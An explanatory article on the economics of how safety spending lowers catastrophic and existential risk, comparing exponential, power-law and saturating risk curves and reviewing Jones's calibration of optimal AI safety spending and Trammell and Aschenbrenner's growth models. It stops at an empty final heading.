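# Modelling how safety spending reduces the risk of catastrophe: functional forms and calibration

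## What a curve of risk against safety spending says

Spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and each additional unit usually lowers it by less than the one before. Economists and researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss) write this relation as a function, δ(x), where x is the amount spent and δ(x) is the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains. The baseline risk, δ0, is the risk at zero spending.

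The function helps whoever controls money, staff or computers decide how much to put into safety before the next unit would do more good elsewhere. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the answer for artificial intelligence as a share of GDP. He notes that the same framework would also work for asteroids or climate change.

The idea is older than the worry about AI. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. People can make the loss smaller (self-insurance) or less likely (self-protection). *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the later literature by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives car seat belts as an example of self-insurance and stronger doors and locks as an example of self-protection.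 Spending along δ(x) is self-protection because it changes the probability of the catastrophe but not its size. A shelter that saves some people after a disaster reduces the loss, so its benefit does not appear on the curve.

### Slope, elasticity and floor

The marginal return is the fall in risk from one more unit of spending, which is the steepness of the curve, −δ′(x). Returns diminish if the curve flattens as spending grows. Courbage and colleagues build this into their basic model by assuming that the curve has a negative first derivative and a positive second one. The elasticity of risk, −xδ′(x)/δ(x), is the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in spending.

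Curves also differ in the level of risk they approach as spending grows. In a multiplicative form, spending scales down whatever risk remains, so the risk tends to zero. The simplest case is δ0·e^(−αx), where the effectiveness parameter α sets how fast risk falls. In a saturating form, the risk levels off at a floor above zero. *Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) illustrates such a floor with a lightning rod, which protects a house against fires started by lightning but not those started by bad wiring.

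The figures below are invented, and both curves start from a baseline risk of 10 percent. In the curve without a floor, each unit of spending halves the whole risk. In the curve with a floor, spending cannot reduce 4 percentage points of the risk, and each unit halves what remains of the other 6.

| Units spent | No floor: residual risk | Fall from last unit (points) | Elasticity | Floor of 4%: residual risk | Fall from last unit (points) | Elasticity |
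|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 0 | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 0.69 | 7% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.39 | 5.5% | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 2.08 | 4.75% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.63 | 2.77 | 4.38% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Both curves have diminishing returns, but their elasticities differ. Without a floor, the elasticity keeps rising as spending grows, because the risk it is a percentage of keeps shrinking. With a floor, it rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. At zero spending the elasticity is zero on both curves, because a one percent increase on zero is still zero. Deciding whether a society should start spending therefore requires the slope of the curve, since the elasticity is uninformative at that point.

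Authors do not use the labels "multiplicative" and "saturating" consistently. The plain exponential is multiplicative in the remaining risk, but the total reduction, δ0(1 − e^(−αx)), levels off at δ0 as spending rises. An author who plots the reduction instead of the remaining risk may well call the same curve saturating. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) multiplies a person's initial probability of illness by a factor that falls with preventive spending, but only to a minimum of 0.7. This form looks multiplicative, but it is saturating because prevention can remove at most 30 percent of the risk. The two forms can be distinguished by whether the remaining risk approaches zero or a positive level as spending grows without limit.

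### A single chance or a continuing hazard

In Jones's model, extinction can happen only at the end of a single period of about ten years, and δ(x) is its probability. But many dangers persist over time. For example, a nuclear war that did not start this year can start next year. For such dangers, the natural quantity is the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

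Getting from the hazard rate to a probability takes one step. To survive a year is to survive every short slice of it in turn, so the chances of surviving the slices multiply, and in the limit of very short slices their product is e^(−H). Here H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe in the period is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−H).

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this formula for the survival of civilisation and calls H "cumulative risk". H is not a probability and can exceed one. A steady hazard rate of 0.1 a month adds up to an H of 1.2 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 70 percent. The hazard rate and the probability are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal over one month, at 10 and 9.5 percent.

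Cutting the hazard rate by a given fraction cuts the probability of catastrophe by a smaller fraction. Suppose the cumulative hazard is ln 4, about 1.39, so that the chance of survival is one in four and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If safety work halves the hazard rate throughout, the cumulative hazard falls to ln 2, the chance of survival rises to one in two, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 50 percent. Halving the probability, to 37.5 percent, would require cutting the hazard by about two thirds.

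The figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models an AI laboratory during a period of fast progress. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a 75 percent chance that the laboratory loses control of its systems if it goes at full speed. His preferred safety policy lowers that probability to 51 percent. When he starts from 25 percent instead, a policy of the same kind lowers it to 14 percent. The second reduction in probability is proportionally larger, at 44 percent against 32, but in both cases the cumulative hazard falls by a little under half.

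The distinction between hazard and probability hardly matters for small risks. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.01 also halves the probability, to within a fraction of a percent of its value, so the difference is negligible at the 1 percent baseline that Jones uses. At high risks, it can change the shape of the curve. Suppose the cumulative hazard is 4, which means a 98 percent chance of catastrophe, and each unit of spending halves it. The hazard falls by 2, then 1, then 0.5, so returns measured in hazard diminish from the start. The probability goes from 98 to 86, then 63, then 39 percent, so the second unit buys about twice as large a fall as the first, and the third slightly more again. A claim that returns diminish is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies hazard or probability.

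A continuing hazard also changes what spending can achieve. If the hazard rate stays above any fixed positive level forever, H grows without bound and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for its total to stay finite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how much timing matters to a planner deciding whether to accept transformative AI. If the extinction risk came once, at the moment of AI takeover, the planner would accept the AI only if the risk was below 0.28 percent. With a tiny immediate risk and the main danger possibly arriving fifty years later, the limit was 1.2 percent. If the risk was continuous and grew with consumption per person, the planner would never accept the AI. A risk percentage is therefore hard to act on unless it comes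 with a statement of when the risk would occur.

The papers use δ and x to mean different things. Jones's δ is the probability of a single event, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's is a hazard rate. Their x is the fraction of feasible consumption that society keeps, so a higher x means less safety and more danger, the reverse of x in Jones.

### What counts as spending

Spending on the horizontal axis can be a yearly flow or a total over a period, and the effectiveness parameter can't be interpreted without knowing which. Jones's baseline assumes that a country investing its entire GDP for one year would eliminate half of the removable risk. In his model, societies spend for ten years, so 5 percent of GDP a year adds up to half a year's GDP, which eliminates about 29 percent of the removable risk on his curve. If the 5 percent were a single payment, the same curve would give a little over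 3 percent. When the effect of past work carries forward, the timing of spending matters as well as the total. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for instance, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by about 0.36.

Safety effort can be measured in units other than money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count the consumption that society gives up. As Gan recounts, an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. Among public proposals, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, while Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets. Gan uses the share of a laboratory's computing power. In his scenario the installed total doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share is twice as much computing after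 half a year. But he assumes that safety learning depends on the share, not the amount, so the doubling alone does not increase what the laboratory learns about safety.

How quickly returns seem to diminish depends partly on whether safety effort is measured in money or in hours of work. If a funder doubles a safety budget while the number of capable researchers stays the same, part of the money goes into higher salaries, so the curve drawn against money flattens sooner than the curve drawn against hours. Both curves are valid, but a parameter taken from one does not apply to the other.

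### When to stop

The rule for how much to spend is short. Keep spending as long as the marginal fall in risk, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the marginal cost, and stop when the two are equal:

−δ′(x) × (value at stake) = marginal cost.

The entry on insurance in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives the example of a merchant who ships goods worth $1 million with a 3 percent chance of losing them. A safer method that cuts the risk by one percentage point saves $10,000 on average, so it is worth buying at any price below that. Cutting the risk by a second percentage point saves another $10,000 on average, and if it costs more than that, the merchant should leave the risk at 2 percent.

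The same reasoning applies to the two curves in the table. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $50 million and each unit of safety costs $1 million. On the curve without a floor, the first unit is worth $2.5 million, the second $1.25 million and the third $625,000, so the right number of whole units is two. On the curve with a floor, the first unit is worth $1.5 million and the second $750,000, so the right number is one. That leaves a risk of 7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent on the other curve. A second unit still isn't worth buying, because its value depends on the slope of the curve and not on its height.

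Ehrlich and Becker derived the rule for a person who maximises expected utility. In their version, which the blog Healthcare Economist reproduces, the gain is the fall in the probability of loss times the difference in utility between the good outcome and the bad one. The cost is the utility of the money spent, averaged over both outcomes because the person pays whether or not the loss happens. In Jones's version, society instead pays out of today's consumption, and what people stand to lose is the discounted value of the rest of their lives.

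McGuire and colleagues proved that more risk-averse people do not always spend more on lowering their risks. Protection must be paid for even if the loss happens, so someone who buys it and still suffers the loss is worse off than someone who suffers the same loss without having paid. The more risk-averse person spends more when the probability of the good outcome is above a critical value, and less when it is below that value, because the spending then resembles a gamble. The "value at stake" in the rule therefore already includes an attitude to risk, and two people who agree on the curve can stop spending at different points.

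Equality between the two sides does not guarantee that the spending level is the best one. Courbage and colleagues point out that the usual assumptions of diminishing returns and rising costs do not ensure it, and McGuire and colleagues show that several spending levels can each be better than the levels near them even when returns diminish. The best level may also be zero, if the first unit costs more than it is worth. Ehrlich and Yin rule out zero by assuming that the first dollar of prevention has an unlimited marginal effect, so everyone in their model spends something. This settles whether to spend before anyone compares costs with benefits, and it relies on the slope at zero, where there may be no data.

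## Multiplicative forms, in which spending scales down the remaining risk

From here on, k stands for the effectiveness parameter in the exponential curve, δ(x) = δ0·e^(−kx), because α means something else in the growth models below. Each unit of spending multiplies the risk by e^(−k), so it removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If k is 0.1, that fraction is about 9.5 percent, and the risk halves with every 6.9 units (ln 2 / k). Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent therefore costs the same as cutting it from 0.010 percent to 0.005 percent.

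Differentiating the curve gives the marginal return,

−δ′(x) = k·δ0·e^(−kx) = k·δ(x),

and multiplying that by x/δ(x) gives the elasticity, kx. The marginal return is always k times the remaining risk, which has an odd consequence for the stopping rule. Spending should stop where k·δ(x) times the value at stake equals the cost of a unit. The risk at that point is the unit cost divided by k times the value at stake, and the baseline has dropped out. Take a catastrophe that would cost $50 million and safety units that cost $1 million, as before, and let each unit halve the risk. If buyers can split units, they should spend until the risk is 2.9 percent, whether it started at 10 percent or at 40. Starting from 40 only means buying two more units on the way.

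In a multiplicative model, the value of one safeguard also depends on the others. Two independent safeguards that each halve the risk would together reduce a 10 percent risk to 2.5 percent. The first one added removes 5 percentage points and the second removes 2.5, although they are equally effective. An evaluator who compares them by percentage points removed will underrate the second one.

### Power laws and the trouble at zero

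In a power law, δ(x) = c·x^(−a), each doubling of spending, rather than each added unit, removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. With a = 1, every doubling halves the risk. With a = 0.3, every doubling cuts it by about 19 percent. The marginal return is a·δ(x)/x, and the elasticity is a at every level of spending. Each successive halving costs more. With a = 1, raising spending from one unit to two halves the risk at a cost of one unit, the next halving costs two, and the one after that costs four.

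This formula fails at zero spending. As x approaches zero, x^(−a) grows without limit, so the "probability" exceeds 100 percent and the formula defines no baseline risk. A hazard rate can exceed one, but an infinite rate implies that a world that spends nothing on safety ends at once. The marginal return to spending is also infinite at zero, so using a pure power law means assuming that the first dollar is worth spending. Ehrlich and Yin make this assumption explicitly.

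Shifting the curve sideways repairs it:

δ(x) = δ0·(1 + x/b)^(−a).

At zero spending the risk is now δ0 and the marginal return is finite, at a·δ0/b. At spending x, the marginal return is a·δ(x)/(b + x) and the elasticity is a·x/(b + x), which rises from zero towards a and reaches a/2 when x equals b. One can read b as the protection that exists before any deliberate spending, such as ordinary caution or work done for other reasons. The power law then applies to the total, b + x. The exponential is the limiting case of the shifted power law as a and b grow large while a/b stays equal to k.

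The invented figures below compare an exponential, in which each unit of spending halves the remaining risk, with a shifted power law in which a and b are both 1. Both curves give the same risk at zero and at one unit of spending.

| Units spent | Exponential: risk | Marginal return (points per unit) | Elasticity | Shifted power: risk | Marginal return (points per unit) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
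| 0 | 10% | 6.9 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.5 | 0.69 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.87 | 2.08 | 2.5% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.08% | 0.05 | 4.85 | 1.25% | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.0003% | 0.0002 | 10.4 | 0.63% | 0.04 | 0.94 |

At fifteen units the two risks differ by a factor of about 2,000. The best level of spending also rises differently with the stakes. Under the exponential, doubling the value at stake raises it by a fixed amount, enough to halve the risk once more. Under the shifted power law, doubling the value at stake multiplies b + x by 2^(1/(1+a)), here about 1.41. The best levels of spending are similar when the stakes are small, but someone who thinks the whole future is at stake will spend far more under the power law, because extra spending continues to reduce risk enough to be worthwhile long after the exponential has flattened.

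### Consumption against safety

Growth economists apply power laws to the hazard rate of a whole civilisation. Aschenbrenner (2020), in a solo paper that preceded his work with Trammell and carries the same title, argues that humanity may be living through a "time of perils". People are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In his draft of September 2019, Aschenbrenner writes the hazard rate as

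δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant, C is the total output of consumption goods and H is the total output of safety goods. Safety goods range from pollution control and non-proliferation treaties to the containment of dangerous laboratories. One percent more consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by β percent. He uses totals and not amounts per person, because the danger of a nuclear winter, for instance, depends on how many warheads exist and not on how many there are per head.

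If consumption and safety outputs both grow by a factor m while the split between them stays the same, the hazard is multiplied by m^(ε−β). When β is larger than ε, growth alone drives the hazard to zero exponentially, the cumulative hazard is finite, and civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely. When the exponents are equal, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. When ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit. Aschenbrenner calls the difference ε − β the scale effect, and says it describes, in a sense, how fragile the world is.

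A society that shifts people from consumption into safety can survive some fragility. The limit depends on research. Let R be the long-run growth in output per person, in percentage points, that one point of population growth sustains in his model, where more people means more researchers and more ideas. Even with nearly everyone working on safety, population growth at rate n pushes the growth rate of the hazard up by (ε − β)·n, because total consumption grows with the number of people. Better safety technology pulls it down by β·R·n. The hazard can therefore fall only if

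(ε − β)/β < R.

Beyond that limit, catastrophe comes whatever society does. Stopping population growth helps only temporarily, because in this model it also stops the growth of safety technology and leaves the hazard high. Letting consumption shrink forever would contain the danger, but people would eventually be too poor for life to be worth living. Below the limit, survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fall fast enough as people get richer. Otherwise, they won't shift enough effort to safety.

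Aschenbrenner uses two trends to judge which case we are in. World output has grown many times over in the past century, and technological danger has arguably grown too. As evidence, he notes that there was no need for a Doomsday Clock before 1945. Meanwhile, effort on preventing existential catastrophe went from roughly nothing to something, so its share of output has probably not fallen. If risk rose although the safety share did not fall, his formula implies that ε exceeds β. For R, he takes a published range of 0.5 to 2 and thinks recent evidence of sharply diminishing returns to research favours the low end.

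He acknowledges that this evidence is thin, because he could find no good data on safety spending as the model defines it. The formula also has a problem. If safety output really was close to zero two centuries ago, a pure power law in H makes the hazard at that time nearly infinite, and the hazard should have fallen steeply ever since unless ε is enormous. He therefore infers the exponents from a historical comparison that starts where the formula breaks down. A shifted version would give the early period a finite hazard, but it would also need a value for b.

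For his simulation he sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, which makes (ε − β)/β equal to one third, well below the lowest value of R. If β were 0.25, the ratio would be 0.6, and civilisation would be doomed at the low end of R. He describes his chosen values as illustrative, not as a formal calibration. He finds the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside, partly because no intervention would help. That is a sensible reason when choosing what to work on, but it isn't evidence about the exponents.

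### The share of consumption that society keeps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the two sectors with one choice. Technology, A, sets the most that society could consume, and society keeps a fraction x of it. It gives up the rest, either by spending it on safety or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate in their draft of December 2024 is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

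This is a power law whose hazard stays finite at zero spending. If society gives up nothing, x equals 1 and the hazard is δ̄·A^α. If s is the share given up, the last factor is (1 − s)^β. When s is small, this is nearly e^(−βs), so small sacrifices reduce the hazard almost exactly as spending does on the exponential curve with k equal to β. Giving up everything reduces the hazard to zero, whereas on the exponential curve it stays above zero at any level of spending.

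Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α > 0, which means that better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same. They do this to concede the pessimists' starting point, that technology has made the world more dangerous and would continue to do so without a change of policy. If consumption stays at a constant fraction of its feasible level, the hazard grows forever at α times the growth rate of technology. α plays the same role as the scale effect ε − β in the older model.

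The condition β > α determines whether safety spending can lower the hazard without a cut in consumption. Consumption is C = A·x, so substituting C/A for x turns the hazard into δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β. If consumption stays constant and all further growth goes into safety, the hazard falls over time if and only if β > α. If β ≤ α, only a fall in consumption towards zero could save civilisation, which the two authors regard as destroying it by other means.

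Returns to safety spending diminish when β is greater than 1. With β equal to 1, each tenth of feasible consumption that society gives up removes a tenth of the original hazard. With β equal to 2, the first tenth removes 19 percent of the hazard, the second 17 percent and the last only 1 percent. With β equal to one half, returns increase instead. The first tenth removes 5 percent and the last 32 percent, so small sacrifices would do little to reduce the hazard.

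Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend β > 1 with an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who judge that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points, a relative cut of about 5.4 percent. The money is about 0.064 percent of the present value of a decade of world consumption. For spending that small to reduce risk that much, β must be above 86.7. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even an estimate wrong by three orders of magnitude would imply diminishing returns somewhere along the curve. The margin for error is large but smaller than that, since a cut in risk about 85 times smaller would already bring β down to 1.

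A β this high is hard to believe along the whole curve, because giving up 1 percent of consumption would cut the hazard by 58 percent and giving up 5 percent would cut it by 99 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the exercise provides no evidence on whether the elasticity is constant in general. Their simulation uses a β of 2, at which giving up 1 percent of consumption cuts the hazard by 2 percent.

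### When a falling hazard falls fast enough

Long-run survival requires a finite cumulative hazard, so a hazard that keeps falling may not be enough. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1 divided by the number of years elapsed, which makes it 1 percent in year 10 and 0.1 percent in year 100. Each time the horizon grows tenfold, the cumulative hazard rises by 0.23 and the chance of survival is multiplied by 0.79, so that chance falls toward zero as the horizon grows. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every fifty years, the cumulative hazard totals 0.072 and the chance of surviving forever is 93 percent.

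In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the path of the hazard under the best policy depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, people eventually give up consumption fast enough for the hazard to fall exponentially, and survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off at a positive rate. Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

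With γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year keeps rising for about 25 more years. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. Raising β alone from 2 to 87 would speed up the long-run fall only to about 1 percent a year, because a planner who can buy safety cheaply takes part of the benefit as extra consumption.

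In this simulation, society gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks. The curve's slope at zero sacrifice is finite, so while people are poor and the future is worth little, the first unit of spending costs more than it returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this unappealing, since safety spending and danger have arguably risen together over the last century. They therefore try a modified curve that is vertical at zero sacrifice, which makes spending start immediately and grow smoothly while the hazard is still rising. The long-run growth rates of spending and the hazard stay the same, but whether the model implies any safety spending today depends on the curve's slope at zero sacrifice.

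In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether faster technological development raises or lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, and concluded that it typically lowers it. The abstract of their December 2025 version instead concerns the growth rate that minimises risk. This rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and below it there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. A passage from the same version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that the rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, because faster growth then adds risk of its own. The 2024 draft already allowed for this in a second hazard function with an exponent on the speed of technological change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a further version, dated 5 January 2026.

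### Exponents that may not stay fixed

Both hazard functions have constant exponents, but there is no strong reason to expect the true values to stay constant. Later safety measures may be far more effective than today's, perhaps because of mature AI, or new weapons might make safety work less effective. Even perfect measurements of ε and β today could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether civilisation can survive.

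A made-up example shows how wrong an extrapolation can be. Let total output grow by 2 percent a year with a fixed split between consumption and safety, and let ε be 0.4 and β 0.25. The annual hazard starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 0.3 percent a year, so an observer in year 50 who knows both exponents and assumes they will stay the same will predict that catastrophe is certain eventually. In year 100 better safety technology raises β to 0.5, and the hazard begins to fall by 0.2 percent a year from the level it has reached. The cumulative hazard over all time is then about 0.79, and the chance of surviving forever is about 45 percent.

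Society might also change ε on purpose, by moving consumption towards less dangerous goods. Aschenbrenner's solo model does not allow this, because all consumption in it is equally risky. The joint model partly addresses this. A choice of x below 1 represents, among other things, bans on risky production processes, so a move to safer goods appears as a sacrifice of consumption and leaves the exponents unchanged. If safer goods cost nothing extra, though, the model overstates how much consumption society must give up for safety.

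On the larger objection, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they chose constant exponents for clarity, and in an appendix they let both elasticities vary with technology and with the size of the sacrifice. They still require the hazard to respond at least as strongly to x as to A at every level of technology. This allows the exponents to change but not to switch order, as they do in the example above. Their argument about wealth holds up best. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. How much safety the money buys is a separate question that depends on the exponents.

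The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the link with consumption. According to *Summary*, a précis of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks, and that without the link to consumption Aschenbrenner's model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that he was criticising an earlier draft and that they believe the newer model withstands the criticism. The newer model does include technology directly, through A^α, but it also assumes that society can bring the hazard as close to zero as it likes, at any level of technology, by giving up enough consumption. If a dangerous discovery stays dangerous however little people produce with it, that assumption is false and part of Thorstad's objection stands.

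### When smaller cuts are worth more

On every curve in this section, equal steps of spending eventually reduce risk by smaller and smaller amounts. For a continuing hazard, however, the value of each step doesn't necessarily fall. If the yearly hazard is constant, the expected time until catastrophe is one divided by the hazard, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note for a world whose technology has stopped advancing. A hazard of 1 percent a year gives an expected 100 years. Permanently halving the hazard, a cut of 0.5 percentage points, adds 100 years to the expected time. Halving it again, a cut of only 0.25 percentage points, adds another 200.

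The exponential curve and the shifted power law both have diminishing returns in risk reduction, but returns in expected survival time can increase on one and diminish on the other. On the exponential curve, expected survival time is e^(kx) divided by the starting hazard, so each unit of spending adds more years than the one before. On the shifted power law, it is (1 + x/b)^a divided by the starting hazard, so each unit adds more years than the last if a is above 1, the same number if a is 1, and fewer if a is below 1.

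The argument depends on the cut being permanent. Halving a 1 percent hazard for a single year raises the chance of surviving that year by half a percentage point. If civilisation can expect to last another century after that, the gain is about half a year. A second halving in the same year adds about a quarter of a year. The returns diminish again because spending in one year does not lower the hazard in later years. If each year's safety has to be paid for separately, the total cost of a permanent cut also grows the longer civilisation lasts.

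Later years must also count as much as earlier ones. A planner who discounts the future at 2 percent a year values a constant stream of good years at one divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. At a hazard of 1 percent, the stream is worth 33 years. Halving the hazard three times raises that to 40, 44 and then 47, and it can never pass 50. Each halving still doubles the expected lifespan, but it adds less value for this planner than the one before.

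For a one-off risk, the argument fails even without discounting. Suppose the world faces a single 10 percent chance of catastrophe and is safe afterwards. Halving the chance saves 5 percent of the value of the future, the next halving saves 2.5 percent, and all further halvings together can save at most the remaining 2.5 percent. This is because the value of the future is multiplied by the chance of reaching it, which cannot exceed one, whereas expected survival time has no upper limit. Jones's single-period model has a one-off risk, so smaller cuts in risk are worth less in that model.

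In reality, a civilisation also faces several hazards at once. If safety work repeatedly halves one hazard while another stays at 0.1 percent a year, the expected survival time can approach 1,000 years but not exceed it. Natural catastrophes would impose a limit even on a civilisation that had removed every danger it created, but that limit would be much higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 a year.

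## Saturating forms, in which some risk cannot be removed

Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk from AI. His curve is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the baseline risk and φ is the share of it that spending can remove, so (1 − φ)δ0 is the floor. The other term is the removable risk, which falls exponentially with spending. Each of N people spends x, so total spending is Nx, and α is the effectiveness parameter. The product αN replaces k from the plain exponential. The floor is zero when φ is 1, which gives the plain exponential, and spending does not reduce the risk at all when φ is 0.

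With a floor, the marginal return on spending is αN times the remaining removable risk, so the total risk can be high even when further spending would hardly reduce it. Under the plain exponential, the marginal return is proportional to all the remaining risk, so a high risk always means that more spending would help a lot.

### Choosing the effectiveness parameter

Nobody has measured α, and few people have intuitions about it. Jones replaces it with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year.

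To turn the answer into α, he scales population and GDP to 1, so that x is the share of GDP spent in every year of a period lasting T years. One year's GDP spread over the period is a share of 1/T each year. Spending that much must leave a fraction 1 − ξ of the removable risk, so e^(−αN/T) = 1 − ξ, and therefore

αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ).

With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10 years, αN is 6.93. Each year's worth of GDP spent on safety then halves the removable risk, however the spending is spread over the decade. In the baseline case, according to Jones's slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

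Jones often approximates αN as ξT. This is accurate when ξ is small, but with T = 10 it gives 5 instead of 6.93 at ξ = 0.5, and 8 instead of 16.1 at ξ = 0.8. The larger problem is that ξ is still a guess. Experience with small budgets would not settle its value, because a small effect could mean either a low φ or a low α.

### The stopping rule as a product

Jones rearranges the stopping rule into

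s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk × remaining risk × value of life,

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety. The value of life is the discounted value of a person's remaining years, expressed in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so the ratio is roughly 180.

For a first rough estimate, Jones multiplies an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180 to get 1.8 percent. He considers this elasticity a plausible lower bound, and the full calibration implies a much higher one.

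That calibration sets δ0 at 1 percent, φ and ξ at 0.5 and T at 10 years. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. At that point the elasticity is 0.275. The value of life is no longer 180, for three reasons:

- The catastrophe comes ten years from now, when a 40-year-old has about 30 years left instead of 40. This lowers 180 to 135.
- Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which lowers it to 122.
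- People who give up 15.8 percent of their income miss each further dollar more, which lowers it to about 103.

Multiplying 0.275 by 0.0067 by 103 gives 0.19, and s/(1 − s) equals 0.19 when s is just under 16 percent.

Jones defends numbers this large by pointing to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

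The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) doubts the comparison in *Existential AI risk*. She points out that people who stayed at home in the pandemic mostly reduced their own risk, and that a government which pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Protection against extinction goes to everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The sacrifices Americans made to save American lives are therefore weak evidence of what they would pay to save all lives.

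### What moves the answer

Jones changes one assumption at a time and solves the model again.

| Change from the baseline | Spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) | Elasticity | Share of removable risk removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 | 67 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 | 44 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 | 80 |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 | 33 |
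| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 | 76 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 | 15 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.237 | 87 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 | 44 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 75 |
| T = 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 | 44 |
| T = 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 76 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 | 87 |

The last row adds a future population as large as today's. Jones values a newborn's life twice as much as a 40-year-old's, so this triples the value at stake.

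Halving either the baseline risk or the value of a life reduces spending to the same 8.3 percent, because φ, δ0 and the value of life affect the spending decision only through their product. Spending is therefore the same for a 1 percent risk that is half removable as for a 0.5 percent risk that is fully removable. For a given amount of removable risk, the size of the floor does not affect spending, although the floor makes up most of the risk that remains (0.5 of the final 0.67 percentage points in the baseline).

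Spending rises and then falls as safety work becomes more effective, from 7.2 percent of GDP when ξ is 0.2 to 15.8 percent at 0.5, then down to 12.5 percent at 0.8. When ξ is 0.2, a dollar removes little risk, so society stops spending with only 15 percent of the removable risk gone. When ξ is 0.8, the first dollar removes more than twice as much risk as in the baseline, but 87 percent of the removable risk is soon gone, which leaves little for further dollars to remove.

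The turning point follows from the marginal return, αNφδ0·e^(−αNs). A higher α raises the marginal return until αNs reaches 1, when spending has removed 63 percent of the removable risk, and lowers it after that. With Jones's other assumptions, recommended spending peaks at 15.9 percent of GDP when ξ is about 0.47. His baseline of 0.5 is therefore close to the value that maximises recommended spending, and a substantially higher or lower value would reduce it. The plain exponential has the same turning point, so the floor does not cause this pattern.

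### Ten million draws

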